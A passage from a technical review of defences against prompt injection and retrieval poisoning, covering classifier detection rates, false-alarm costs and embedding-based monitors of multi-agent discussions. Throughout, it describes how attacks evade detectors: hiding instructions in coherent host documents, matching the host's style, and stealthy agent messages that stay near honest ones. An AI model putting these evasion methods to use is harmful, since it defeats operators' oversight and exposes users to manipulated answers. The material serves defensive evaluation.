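Many products use a trained injection classifier, a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of attacks and ordinary text. It outputs the probability that its input contains an injection and needs no reference set of legitimate documents. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 released detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate assistants that use software tools, and Liu planted instructions in what the tools returned. The table gives detection rates for five of the detectors, with each detector's threshold set separately for each benchmark to allow 1 per cent false positives.

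| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard's training data explains its first two results. The data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. None contained the attacks in Liu's test set, but the same process had generated both halves of the benchmark. Training on an attack's wording alone was not enough for PIGuard to detect it reliably. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1 per cent of the outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8 per cent of the outputs containing the other nine.

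Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. It had trained on the same form of input, instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, but Liu found no overlap between its training data and the attacks in any of the three benchmarks. So a detector can catch a high share of unfamiliar planted instructions, at least when nobody has written them to evade it. Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds because all of the attacks were fixed in advance.

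A single score can hide whether a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested classifiers on subject areas that were new to them. One missed far more attacks in text about code but raised few false alarms. Another still caught attacks in text about code but flagged more harmless legal text. The usual F1 score hid this difference, even though a company worried about data theft would choose a different detector from one worried about blocked contracts.

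### What a host document does to a classifier's score

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied instructions with harmless wording, such as a planted request to reply in another language or in emoji. ProtectAI-v2, a widely used classifier, gave these instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a host document. The classifier was therefore less likely to flag them when they were placed in a document, as they are in an indirect injection.

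Biswas tested whether the extra length was responsible by surrounding the same instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. At 600 characters, the average score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding, so the classifier was responding to how ordinary the surrounding text looked.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 failed in another way. Its larger version gave the harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.001 when they appeared alone and 0.005 when they were in a document. It responded more to wording that was harmful in itself, so its scores for these instructions were already too low to fall much when a document was added.

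Biswas's results also show the difference between a badly placed threshold and a lost signal. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless standalone prompts, then tested planted instructions that change the form of the model's output. A general-purpose language model, asked whether each text contained an injection, missed 80.5 per cent of these instructions. Its AUROC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1 per cent of clean documents, so a lower threshold should catch many more. ProtectAI-v2 missed fewer, 69.3 per cent, but only because it also flagged 39.7 per cent of clean documents. Its AUROC was 0.424, slightly worse than guessing, and it missed 99.3 per cent when Biswas reset the threshold to allow 1 per cent false positives on those documents.

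A person reviewing doubtful cases would not have caught the attacks these detectors missed, because those attacks scored near zero and would not have been sent for review.

The evidence comes from one source of host documents, with the instruction always at the end. Biswas reports a median input length of 19 tokens, which is very short for an email plus an instruction, so either many host texts were fragments or the count left them out. The size of the effect in long documents is therefore uncertain, although the comparison with padding suggests it would not disappear.

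Classifiers and outlier scores that give a whole passage one score share a weakness: the legitimate part can hide the rest, as in the earlier example of a 20-sentence page. The cause differs, however. An outlier score depends on where the whole text lands among the embeddings, and even meaningless filler can change that position. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the medical poison with clean sentences, DRS missed 98.8 per cent of it, and with the same kind of text in shuffled order it missed 99.0 per cent. The classifier ProtectAI-v2 was misled by a coherent document, not by padding.

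A classifier's behaviour also depends on its training examples, so training it on instructions inside documents may correct the problem, as the results for Horizon-Labs suggest. An outlier score does not learn from examples of attacks, but it can flag injected text that is not an instruction. These classifiers were built to find instructions, so they would probably not flag the false sentence about the expenses portal.

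Scoring each sentence separately could help both kinds of detector, though it would also cause more false alarms. ProtectAI-v2 could then score a planted instruction without the surrounding document. This would not help Prompt Guard 2, which scored the same instructions near zero even on their own.

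## What do false alarms cost?

Injected text is rare in most collections, so a detector with a low false-positive rate can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a store holds 1,000,000 passages and an attacker planted 100 of them. A detector that catches 95 per cent of planted passages finds 95. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 legitimate passages, it raises 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are correct, or 0.94 per cent.

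### Why most alarms are wrong

If *π* is the injected share of all passages, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

When *π* is tiny, a better detection rate barely helps. Catching all 100 planted passages would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 1.9 per cent. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one legitimate passage in 10,500. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each of the 10,094 alarms would need about 336 hours, or three and a half hours for each planted passage found.

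The argument comes from intrusion detection, where software searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct. At one in 100,000, about two-thirds would be. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is.

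The problem is harder to see in test sets because they contain so much injected text. Kumar and Sahaym used four collections in which 1.5 to 2.3 per cent of documents were poisoned. At 2 per cent, 66 per cent of the alarms from the detector in the first example would be right. The proportion is different again for a filter that runs after retrieval. An attacker's passages may fill the results for a targeted question, so alarms there are probably right, but most questions are not targeted.

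*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of three or more documents with unusually similar embeddings, a clue that TrustRAG also uses. On Natural Questions, *CleanBase* caught 90.4 per cent of 500 *PoisonedRAG* passages and flagged 1.8 per cent of 2,681,468 legitimate ones. That is about 48,000 legitimate passages and 452 planted ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged passages was planted. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can wrongly flag many documents, but argue that removing them does little harm because other documents contain the same information.

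### Errors within one question

A system usually retrieves several passages per question, and each is another chance of a false alarm. With five legitimate passages, a false-positive rate of 2 per cent and independent errors, the chance of losing at least one passage is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096,

or 9.6 per cent. With ten passages it is 18.3 per cent.

False alarms often aren't independent, because passages retrieved for the same question may share a source, a template or an unusual term that triggers the detector. If false alarms always occurred together, the chance of losing any passages would drop to 2 per cent, but the system would then lose all five and have nothing to answer from. The average loss would still be 0.1 passages per question.

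In Liu's tests on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, where a task involves about 3.5 outputs on average, the injection classifier ProtectAI-v2 flagged 30.1 per cent of outputs and at least one output in 69.1 per cent of tasks. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged slightly more outputs, 31.9 per cent, but in only 53.6 per cent of tasks, so its errors must have been more concentrated in particular tasks. If every task had 3.5 outputs and errors were independent, both classifiers would have flagged at least one output in between 71 and 74 per cent of tasks.

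Running several detectors together also produces more false alarms. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for web-browsing agents, found that a combination's false-positive rate was nearly the sum of the individual detectors' rates, because each detector flagged different harmless text.

### Intended and measured rates

A threshold set to flag 1 per cent of clean text may flag a very different share in use. Kumar and Sahaym measured defences' false-alarm rates and compared them with the target rates.

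| Defence | Intended | Measured average | Natural Questions | Medical | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| RAGuard | 10% | 9.8% | 6.5% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| DRS | 1% | 10.3% | 15.4% | 3.5% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| RAGDefender | None stated | 5.7% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | None stated | 24.4% | 14.9% | 1.4% | 66.5% | 14.7% |

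RAGuard came close to its target false-alarm rate, but that target is high. It is 2.5 per cent for each of four cut-offs, which adds up to 10 per cent if the cut-offs flag different passages.

DRS flagged ten times as many legitimate passages as intended, even after Kumar and Sahaym corrected their version. They set its threshold using documents retrieved for 20 questions and tested it on documents retrieved for 40 others. Documents retrieved for the same question tend to be alike, so hundreds of them may cover only about 20 subjects. A document on a new subject could look like an outlier, which may explain the extra false alarms.

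TrustRAG's first stage uses cut-offs fixed in advance. Like the contradiction filter, which had a false-alarm rate of 42.0 per cent, it has no target false-alarm rate. Its search for dense clusters flagged two-thirds of the legitimate financial passages, possibly because financial reports repeat a lot of standard wording.

A measured false-positive rate can also mislead if the harmless examples are unlike ordinary use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for poisoned agent memories. Its original false-positive rate came from sessions in which the memory was poisoned but no data leaked. A follow-up test used 4,360 ordinary sessions, with stored facts such as meeting times and project deadlines. The detector flagged all 1,713 sessions in which the agent recalled a memory before sending a message, and none of the other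 2,647. The overall false-positive rate was therefore 39 per cent, although it depends on how often the experiment required agents to consult their memory.

Measuring a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of text. Horizon-Labs, the best classifier in Liu's agent tests, raised no false alarms on 339 AgentDojo outputs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.9 per cent. That is nearly 100 times the rate at which half the alarms would be correct in the store of a million passages.

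### When the collection changes

In the earlier example, the company's help pages have an average distance from the centroid of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 2.3 per cent of them cross the threshold of 0.40. The company then buys a smaller firm and adds its pages, which have an average distance of 0.36 and the same standard deviation. About 21 per cent of the new pages cross the threshold, although none of them contains injected text.

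The company can recalculate the centroid and threshold with the new pages included, but any text planted in those pages then counts as normal. A more varied collection also needs a higher threshold. If the combined pages have an average distance of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.08, a threshold two standard deviations above the average is 0.49, so a planted page at a distance of 0.45 would now pass.

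A fixed detector's false-positive rate can vary widely between collections. Jin and colleagues ran an early Prompt Guard classifier on six collections, and it flagged 0.3 per cent of documents in a scientific collection, 31.1 per cent in a financial one and 57.5 per cent in HotpotQA, which comes from Wikipedia. It flagged 35.9 per cent in Natural Questions, also from Wikipedia, so knowing a collection's source isn't enough to predict the rate. CleanBase, which calculates a separate threshold for each collection, averaged between 0.2 and 4.0 per cent. But it works very differently from a classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate thresholds helped.

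A change of format can have a similar effect. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 0.5 per cent of web pages and 1.2 per cent of emails, but 66.9 per cent of the structured records in τ-bench. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0 to 6.7 per cent and hardly changed its detection rate at the default threshold. A company that starts exporting its help pages in a new format could therefore get many more false alarms, even if the pages' content stayed the same.

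Testing a classifier on similar text does help predict its false alarms. Most classifiers that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo also raised many on τ-bench, while their false alarm rates on ordinary prose predicted their rates on both benchmarks poorly.

### A security forum and an encyclopedia

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton compared four detection methods on 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site for security specialists and 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The first measured each document's distance from the centroid, and the second measured how rare its words were in the collection. The third identified documents that searches returned together unusually often. The fourth, a retrieval-pattern score, compared how often sensitive and ordinary searches fetched a document.

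| Method | Best F1, Wikipedia | Best F1, security forum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centroid | 0.182 | 0.014 | 13 |
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 | 40 |
| Returned together | 0.182 | 0.003 | 62 |
| Retrieval pattern | 0.632 | 0.171 | 3.7 |

Thornton describes detection as 13 to 62 times harder on the security forum for the first three methods. These figures are ratios of F1 scores, and the forum scores are so close to zero that a few more false alarms or misses could change the ratios a lot. The scores also come from only nine attacks per collection. The results are better evidence that these methods failed on the forum than of exactly how much harder detection was there.

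The rare-word score shows most clearly why the collection matters. It averages the inverse document frequency of a document's words, which for a word found in *n* of *N* documents is log(*N*/*n*). Suppose "exfiltration" (the theft of data from a network) appears in 20 of the Wikipedia articles and 3,000 of the forum documents. Its score is 8.5 in the Wikipedia collection and 3.1 in the forum collection. A planted document about stealing data is full of such words, so it stands out among the Wikipedia articles but looks ordinary among the forum's security questions.

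The effect depends on how closely the attack matches the collection, not on whether the language is technical. A false sentence about expense claims would blend in on a company's help pages but stand out on the security forum. Attackers usually want to change answers on subjects the collection covers, so the words they need are often already common there.

Thornton also reports how many alerts two of the methods would produce at fixed false-positive rates.

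| Method | Collection | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval pattern | Security forum | 0.01% | 16.7% | 6.8 |
| Retrieval pattern | Wikipedia | 0.01% | 66.7% | 9.7 |
| Rare words | Security forum | 0.1% | 66.7% | 68 |
| Rare words | Wikipedia | 0.1% | 100% | 97 |

If the detector scores every document once a day, the number of daily alerts is the size of the collection multiplied by the false-positive rate. A person could check seven or ten alerts a day, but on the forum that person would find only one planted document in six.

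The forum result for rare words doesn't fit the F1 scores. A detection rate of 66.7 per cent requires at least three planted documents. If the method caught two of three and raised 68 false alarms, its F1 would be about 0.05, five times the best score reported for it. With more planted documents at the same detection rate, F1 would be even higher. The retrieval-pattern figures are more plausible, though they come from the same small sample.

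### Who loses legitimate text

Some kinds of document trigger more false alarms than others. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its full set of defences flagged 5.7 per cent of legitimate retrievals, mostly text that resembled instructions, such as documentation of system commands. *PIDS-Bench* found that trained detectors gave some harmless security documents almost the maximum injection score, though the documents contained no attempt to override anything. No threshold solved the problem, even when the target allowed false positives on 10 per cent of such documents. Security staff may therefore be the people most likely to lose access to pages about prompt injection.

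Outlier scores can wrongly flag documents on rare subjects, such as the company's single page about parking permits, because these documents have few neighbours. Removing such a page also does more harm, since no other page can replace it. *CleanBase* includes the closest test of this harm. Jin and colleagues sampled legitimate documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged, and had a language model write a question from each. The search retrieved 93.8 per cent of the source documents with no defence, but only 10.3 per cent after Prompt Guard had removed everything it flagged. On ordinary test questions, the same removal lowered the figure only from 53.9 to 48.9 per cent.

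This test doesn't compare the detectors fairly. Prompt Guard had by far the most false alarms, so most of the sample probably came from its mistakes, while CleanBase's 85.0 per cent partly reflects how few of the sampled documents it had flagged. The test does show, however, that an average over ordinary questions can hide a severe loss for people who need a removed document. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) uses such an average to argue that dropping a few harmless passages rarely matters. Its filter, which removes passages that influence the answer unusually strongly, had an average false-positive rate of 0.24 and reduced accuracy by 4 to 6 per cent when there was no attack.

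Filters may also remove new information, such as the one correct page about a genuine new portal. How often this happens is unknown. Kumar and Sahaym planned a test on legitimate updates but dropped it.

These studies also don't report false alarms separately for minority languages and dialects. Text in these may be flagged more often, because a reference set written mostly in one language can make others look abnormal. If 10 of a company's 1,000 help pages are in Welsh, a detector could wrongly flag all 10 of them and 10 of the 990 English pages. Its overall false-positive rate would be 2 per cent, and the company could find the problem only by calculating the rate for each language.

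False alarms also burden reviewers, who may start to ignore the alerts. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but cited studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and other industrial plants. These suggested that most operators would lose trust in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. In the million-passage example, 99 per cent are false. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also argues that interrupting legitimate work reduces trust in a safeguard, but neither source has data on how reviewers respond to injection alerts.

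### Blocking, escalating and down-weighting

The right response to an alarm depends on the costs of the possible mistakes. Let wrongly blocking a legitimate passage cost 1, admitting an injected one cost *ρ* and having a person check cost *c*. If a passage has probability *p* of being injected, the expected costs are

- *pρ* for letting it through,
- 1 − *p* for blocking it, and
- *c* for escalating it to a reviewer, assuming the reviewer is always right.

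Without a reviewer, blocking has the lower expected cost when *p* is above 1/(1 + *ρ*), the rule Kumar and Sahaym use. In the million-passage example, an average alarm has a *p* of 0.0094, so blocking is justified only if a miss costs more than about 105 times as much as a wrongly blocked passage. That may be true when injected text could make an agent leak customer records, but probably not when the worst outcome is bad advice about a train fare. If a miss costs 10 times as much, letting the passage through has an expected cost of 0.094 times that of a wrongly blocked passage, and a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

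The rule needs accurate probabilities, which are hard to get. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their scorer on retrieved passages of which 34.3 per cent were poisoned, then ran it where the share ranged from 9.0 to 74.6 per cent. In 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, the cost-based threshold led to the same decisions as a fixed threshold of 0.5. In five of those, the costs were equal, which put the cost-based threshold at 0.5 too. In the other seven, no scores fell between the two thresholds. The rule helped in some cases where the scores were less extreme. On poisoned legal text padded to the usual length, it cut the calculated harm per 1,000 questions from 4,195 to 2,585.

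Escalation suits a store that staff can clean before anyone uses it, but it works less well for an agent in the middle of a task. Liu counts a task as blocked whether the system drops a flagged output or stops to ask a person, because the user loses the task either way. In one example, PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message that only confirmed a password change. A system can also check the model's response automatically. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that this can undo some of the excessive filtering.

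*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, since acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. For injected text, a defender could wait for a second alarm about the same source. If everything from a source were either planted or legitimate, and the alarms were independent, a second alarm would raise the probability that the text was planted from 0.94 per cent to about 47 per cent in the million-passage example. But odd formatting could trigger both alarms on a legitimate source, and an attacker who plants only one passage would not trigger a second alarm.

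Down-weighting keeps a flagged passage but lowers its rank or its influence on the answer. This limits the harm from a false alarm, but it also lets some injected text reach the model. The rank-weighted version of ReliabilityRAG showed that a lower rank can greatly reduce a planted instruction's chance of success. But if the system passes only the top five passages to the model, moving one from fifth place to sixth blocks it.

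Down-weighting is most useful for pages on rare subjects. The parking page can still come first for a question about permits, because no other page covers them. A planted page on an equally obscure subject can also come first for the same reason.

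## Can injected text stay close to legitimate text?

Outlier and topic scores flag text that lies far from a legitimate reference, so an attacker who knows this can try to write text that stays close. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) prove that such a detector must accept everything within a certain distance of legitimate text. They then test whether harmful messages can stay close to legitimate ones.

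### The region a detector must accept

The theorem's score, *s*, runs the opposite way from an outlier score. High values mean legitimate, and the detector accepts an embedding *h* if *s*(*h*) is at least 0. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The score changes by at most *L* for each unit of straight-line distance between two embeddings.
- Every legitimate embedding scores at least *γ*, a number greater than 0.

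It follows that the detector accepts every embedding within *γ*/*L* of a legitimate one. If *h* is that close to a legitimate embedding *b*, then

*s*(*h*) ≥ *s*(*b*) − *L* · (*γ*/*L*) ≥ *γ* − *γ* = 0.

With *γ* = 2 and *L* = 10, the distance *γ*/*L* is 0.2. An embedding 0.1 away from a legitimate one scores at least 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1, and one 0.2 away scores at least 0. At 0.3 the lower limit is −1, so the detector may or may not reject the text. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves the distance unchanged, because *γ* and *L* both grow tenfold.

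For some scores, *L* is easy to find. Moving an embedding by 0.1 changes its distance from a centroid by at most 0.1, so *L* is 1 for a score based on that distance. Suppose the company's detector accepts any help page within 0.9 of the centroid, and the farthest legitimate page is at 0.8. Then *γ* is 0.1, and the detector accepts any planted page within 0.1 of a legitimate page. *L* is much harder to find for a trained neural network. Zhang and colleagues did not measure *γ* or *L* for the detectors they tested.

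The assumption about *γ* fails if the detector wrongly flags even one legitimate text. But the same proof works for one text at a time. If *L* is 10 and a legitimate text has a score of 2, the detector also accepts every text within 0.2 of it, regardless of how it classifies other texts.

The theorem shows that this region exists, but not that it contains any harmful text. An exact copy of a legitimate page, for example, is at distance zero and does no harm. An attacker needs text that changes what the model does while barely changing the embedding. The false sentence about the expenses portal may well do this. The embedding detectors could hardly distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones, which suggests that many other false claims would also work. How often attackers can succeed depends on the encoder and the claim, and has to be measured by experiment.

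### Why a tighter boundary flags more legitimate text

Zhang and colleagues argue that training makes the problem worse. If the attacks in a detector's training data lie far from the legitimate messages, the detector can separate the two without drawing a tight boundary around the legitimate ones. It then accepts a large region that contains no legitimate messages, and an attacker can place injected text there.

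The company can tighten the boundary, but this rejects unusual legitimate pages before it rejects a planted page that imitates a typical one. If the company lowers its limit from 0.9 to 0.8, *γ* falls to zero. Below 0.8, the detector starts to reject unusual legitimate pages, such as the one about parking permits. If typical pages are 0.5 from the centroid, a planted page at the same distance gets through until the limit drops below 0.5, and by then the detector also rejects every legitimate page farther out.

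Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, measured the trade-off between false positives and missed attacks for their detector, AcMAS, which uses cosine distance from a centroid. It worked best at a threshold of 0.12. At a tighter threshold of 0.08, its false-positive rate was 12 per cent, and at a looser one of 0.16, it missed 15 per cent of attacks.

### Messages between agents

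Zhang and colleagues ran their experiment on groups of language model agents. The agents discuss a question over several rounds, and the system then combines their answers, for example by majority vote. The attacker controls some of the agents and uses their messages to argue for a wrong answer. This gives the attacker more power than planting text in a document, because the attacker's agents can reply to the others.

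The agents ran on small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B or GPT-4o-mini) and worked on questions from MMLU (multiple choice on academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BBH (difficult reasoning).

The experiment tested two published defences that rely on embeddings. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns the agents' messages into embeddings and links them in a graph of who wrote to whom. A graph neural network trained on labelled attacks estimates the probability that each agent is under attack, and the system cuts flagged agents' outgoing links. In its original tests, with GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain, the defence reduced the success rate of planted misinformation on one set of questions from 45.9 to 27.5 per cent.

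*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) needs no labelled attacks. It trains a network to rebuild the embeddings and links of a discussion between agents as it develops. The system gives each agent an anomaly score based on how badly the network rebuilds that agent's messages and links, then removes the agent with the highest score.

Zhang and colleagues compared the kind of attack used in earlier work, which they call obvious, with three kinds of near-benign message:

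- Slow Drift messages begin close to legitimate ones and shift a little in each round.
- Benign Wrapper messages consist mostly of ordinary reasoning, with a short directive added.
- Chaos Seeding messages encourage the honest agents to disagree, so that legitimate messages become more varied.

The table gives average cosine distances between pairs of messages.

| Pair of messages | Obvious attack | Slow Drift | Benign Wrapper | Chaos Seeding |
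|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and honest agent | 0.236 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.205 |
| Honest agents, same answer | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.109 |
| Honest agents, different answers | 0.198 | 0.152 | 0.162 | 0.239 |

Under the obvious attack, the attacker's messages were farther from honest messages than disagreeing honest agents' messages were from each other. Under Benign Wrapper and Chaos Seeding, they were closer. A threshold low enough to catch those messages would also flag many honest agents for ordinary disagreement. Slow Drift messages still stood out slightly.

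These averages don't show whether the messages fell inside the region that the theorem guarantees. That depends on *γ*, *L* and the distance to the nearest legitimate message, which can be much smaller than the average distance.

The smaller distances made the attacker harder to pick out. Zhang and colleagues report how well an embedding outlier score separated the attacker's agents from honest ones, apparently as AUROC. In the first round, it was 0.94 for the obvious attack and about 0.6 on average for the other three, and it fell further in later rounds.

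### What the attacker gives up

The next table shows the accuracy of the group's answers on MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack. The last column gives results for a defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, described below.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Sender's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Obvious | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
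| Slow Drift | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| Benign Wrapper | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
| Chaos Seeding | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

The stealthier attacks did less damage than the obvious one. Without a defence, they lowered accuracy by 24.8 to 28.4 points, while the obvious attack lowered it by 43.6 points.

G-Safeguard's results against the stealthier attacks were mixed, although the paper's title suggests that the embedding defences failed against all of them. With G-Safeguard, the group was slightly more accurate under Slow Drift and Chaos Seeding than under the obvious attack, mostly because those two attacks were weaker to begin with. G-Safeguard added 21.0 points of accuracy under the obvious attack, but only 6.8 under Slow Drift and 4.0 under Chaos Seeding. Under Benign Wrapper, it made the group 9.4 points less accurate than it was with no defence. GUARDIAN made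 the group less accurate under all three stealthier attacks. Zhang and colleagues explain that a defence can do harm if it removes honest messages or leaves the attacker in place.

Even so, both defences limited the damage an attacker could do. With no defence, the attacker's best option was the obvious attack, which reduced accuracy to 21.4 per cent. Against either defence, the best of the four options was Benign Wrapper, which reduced it to 30.2 per cent. A detector that attackers can evade may still be worth having if evading it forces them to use a weaker message.

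Results on the other models and questions were also mixed. Averaged over the three stealthier attacks, G-Safeguard did better than no defence in six of the nine combinations of model and question set, by up to 8.7 points, but it did 15 points worse with Llama on BBH. GUARDIAN did worse than no defence in seven of the nine. Zhang and colleagues compared the obvious and stealthier attacks only on MMLU with Llama, so the effect of stealth in the other combinations is unknown.

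### Does stealth always cost force?

*Is Monitoring Enough?* (Xiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss of effectiveness when attacks were made less conspicuous. The researchers used G-Safeguard and two other detectors, one at a time, to monitor discussions between GPT-4o agents and block suspicious messages. The detectors caught at least 93.5 per cent of the messages from two existing attacks, but at most 8.4 per cent after the researchers adapted those attacks to be less conspicuous. However, the adapted attacks reduced the group's accuracy by at most 7.6 points, compared with 34 to 53 points for the original attacks without monitoring. Since the detectors blocked so few of the adapted messages, most of the loss of effectiveness must have come from making the messages milder.

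Xiang and colleagues designed an attack specifically for monitored discussions, and its success rate exceeded 40 per cent in many experiments.

Xu and colleagues got a more favourable result for G-Safeguard. They tested it on messages that copied the format and style of legitimate ones and differed only in their intent and false content. When the agents spoke in rounds, G-Safeguard caught 80 to 82 per cent of the compromised agents, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, but it also flagged 20 to 23 per cent of the honest agents. When agents acted at irregular times, as they do in many real systems, its AUROC fell to 0.67–0.71 and its false-positive rate rose to 45–47 per cent.

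The same detector caught about four-fifths of the stealthy attackers in one study and less than a tenth of the stealthy messages in another. The studies used different attacks, and Xiang and colleagues' main results don't include a false-positive rate, so part of the gap may come from where each study set the threshold. Injected text that matches the style of legitimate text also won't necessarily have a similar embedding. Xu and colleagues' detection rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.35.

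In other settings, stealth can make an attack stronger. In *Blind Spots in the Guard*, Pai (2026) planted instructions in short financial, legal and general documents. Some were standard commands to ignore earlier instructions. Others pursued the same goal in the host document's own wording and tone, such as a recommendation to sell a share that reads like part of the analysis. The detector was a language model given a few labelled examples, so the test concerns wording and meaning in general, not embedding distance.

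| Model | Injected text | Detection rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 93.8% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | In the document's style | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Standard | 100% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | In the document's style | 55.6% | 65.9% |

Blending in made the attack less successful on Llama and more successful on Gemini. If the system blocked everything the detector flagged, and detection and success were independent, blending in would raise the share of attacks that got through and worked from about 1 to 11 per cent on Llama and from 0 to 29 per cent on Gemini. An attacker can therefore do better with much weaker messages if the detector catches nearly all the stronger ones.

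Pai also gave the detector three examples of injected text in the document's style, one for each subject area. Its detection rate for such text rose from 54.8 to 90.4 per cent on Gemini, but only from 11.1 to 19.4 per cent on Llama. A more capable model may therefore learn to recognise this kind of text from very few examples. The main results don't give a false-positive rate, though, and a detector given these examples could easily flag genuine expert recommendations.

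Two other attacks make injected text less conspicuous. *TopicAttack* (2025) reports that instructions introduced through a gradual change of topic succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in most tests, and usually more often than abrupt ones. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026), Pereira, Maia and Praça spread a false claim over several documents, and most of the text scored as normal on their own rule-based measure, which does not use embeddings.

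### The confidence of the sender's model

Zhang and colleagues propose looking at how certain the sending model was when it wrote each token, which the attacker's wording doesn't directly reveal. Earlier research found that low certainty often goes with wrong answers, so a model that has to argue for an answer it would not otherwise give may be less sure of what to write next.

At each step, a language model gives every possible token *v* a probability *p*(*v*). The entropy of these probabilities measures the model's uncertainty:

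*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*).

The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 if one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The method averages only the highest entropies in a message, so that many predictable words can't outweigh a few uncertain ones, and turns the result into a confidence score. The system then either blocks messages with low scores or attaches the score to each message and tells the other agents to give less weight to messages with low scores.

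A perplexity filter uses only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the text, usually from a separate model. The confidence score needs the full set of probabilities, or a good part of it, from the model that wrote the message.

In the first round, confidence scored 0.91 at separating attackers from honest agents under the obvious attack, almost as high as embeddings. Under the stealthier attacks, confidence still scored 0.83 to 0.84, while embeddings fell to about 0.6. The defence gave the highest accuracy under attack for every model and question set, 5.6 to 19.1 points above no defence. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

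The gains varied by attack. On MMLU with Llama, the defence added 26.2 points under Slow Drift, 9.0 under Benign Wrapper and 6.6 under Chaos Seeding. The three stealthier attacks were constrained on embedding distance but not on confidence, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who tried to keep confidence high. An agent that repeats a false claim from a poisoned memory might also write it with full confidence, because nothing marks the claim as false.

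The main limitation is that the method needs token probabilities from the sending model. Zhang and colleagues could read these directly for Llama and Qwen, which they ran on their own machines, and OpenAI's service returned them for GPT-4o-mini. A web page or an email arrives without them. If an employee types the false sentence about the expenses portal into a help page, there is no sending model. The company could run the page through its own model, but that would amount to a perplexity filter.

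AcMAS, the detector from Xu and colleagues, applies the centroid score to the list of numbers in the model's final layer after the last token of a message, instead of to a text embedding. On the messages that copied the style of legitimate ones, AcMAS caught 94 to 95 per cent of compromised agents with a false-positive rate of 4 to 6 per cent, whether or not the agents spoke in rounds.

Measuring distance from a centroid in a model's internal activity requires even more access than the confidence score does, because few commercial services expose that activity. The theorem also applies here, since distance from a centroid changes smoothly in any space. An attacker who can only write text may find it harder to control the model's internal activity than to choose a text with a suitable embedding. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to shift that activity gradually,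 and they do not resolve the question.

### Comparing finished reports

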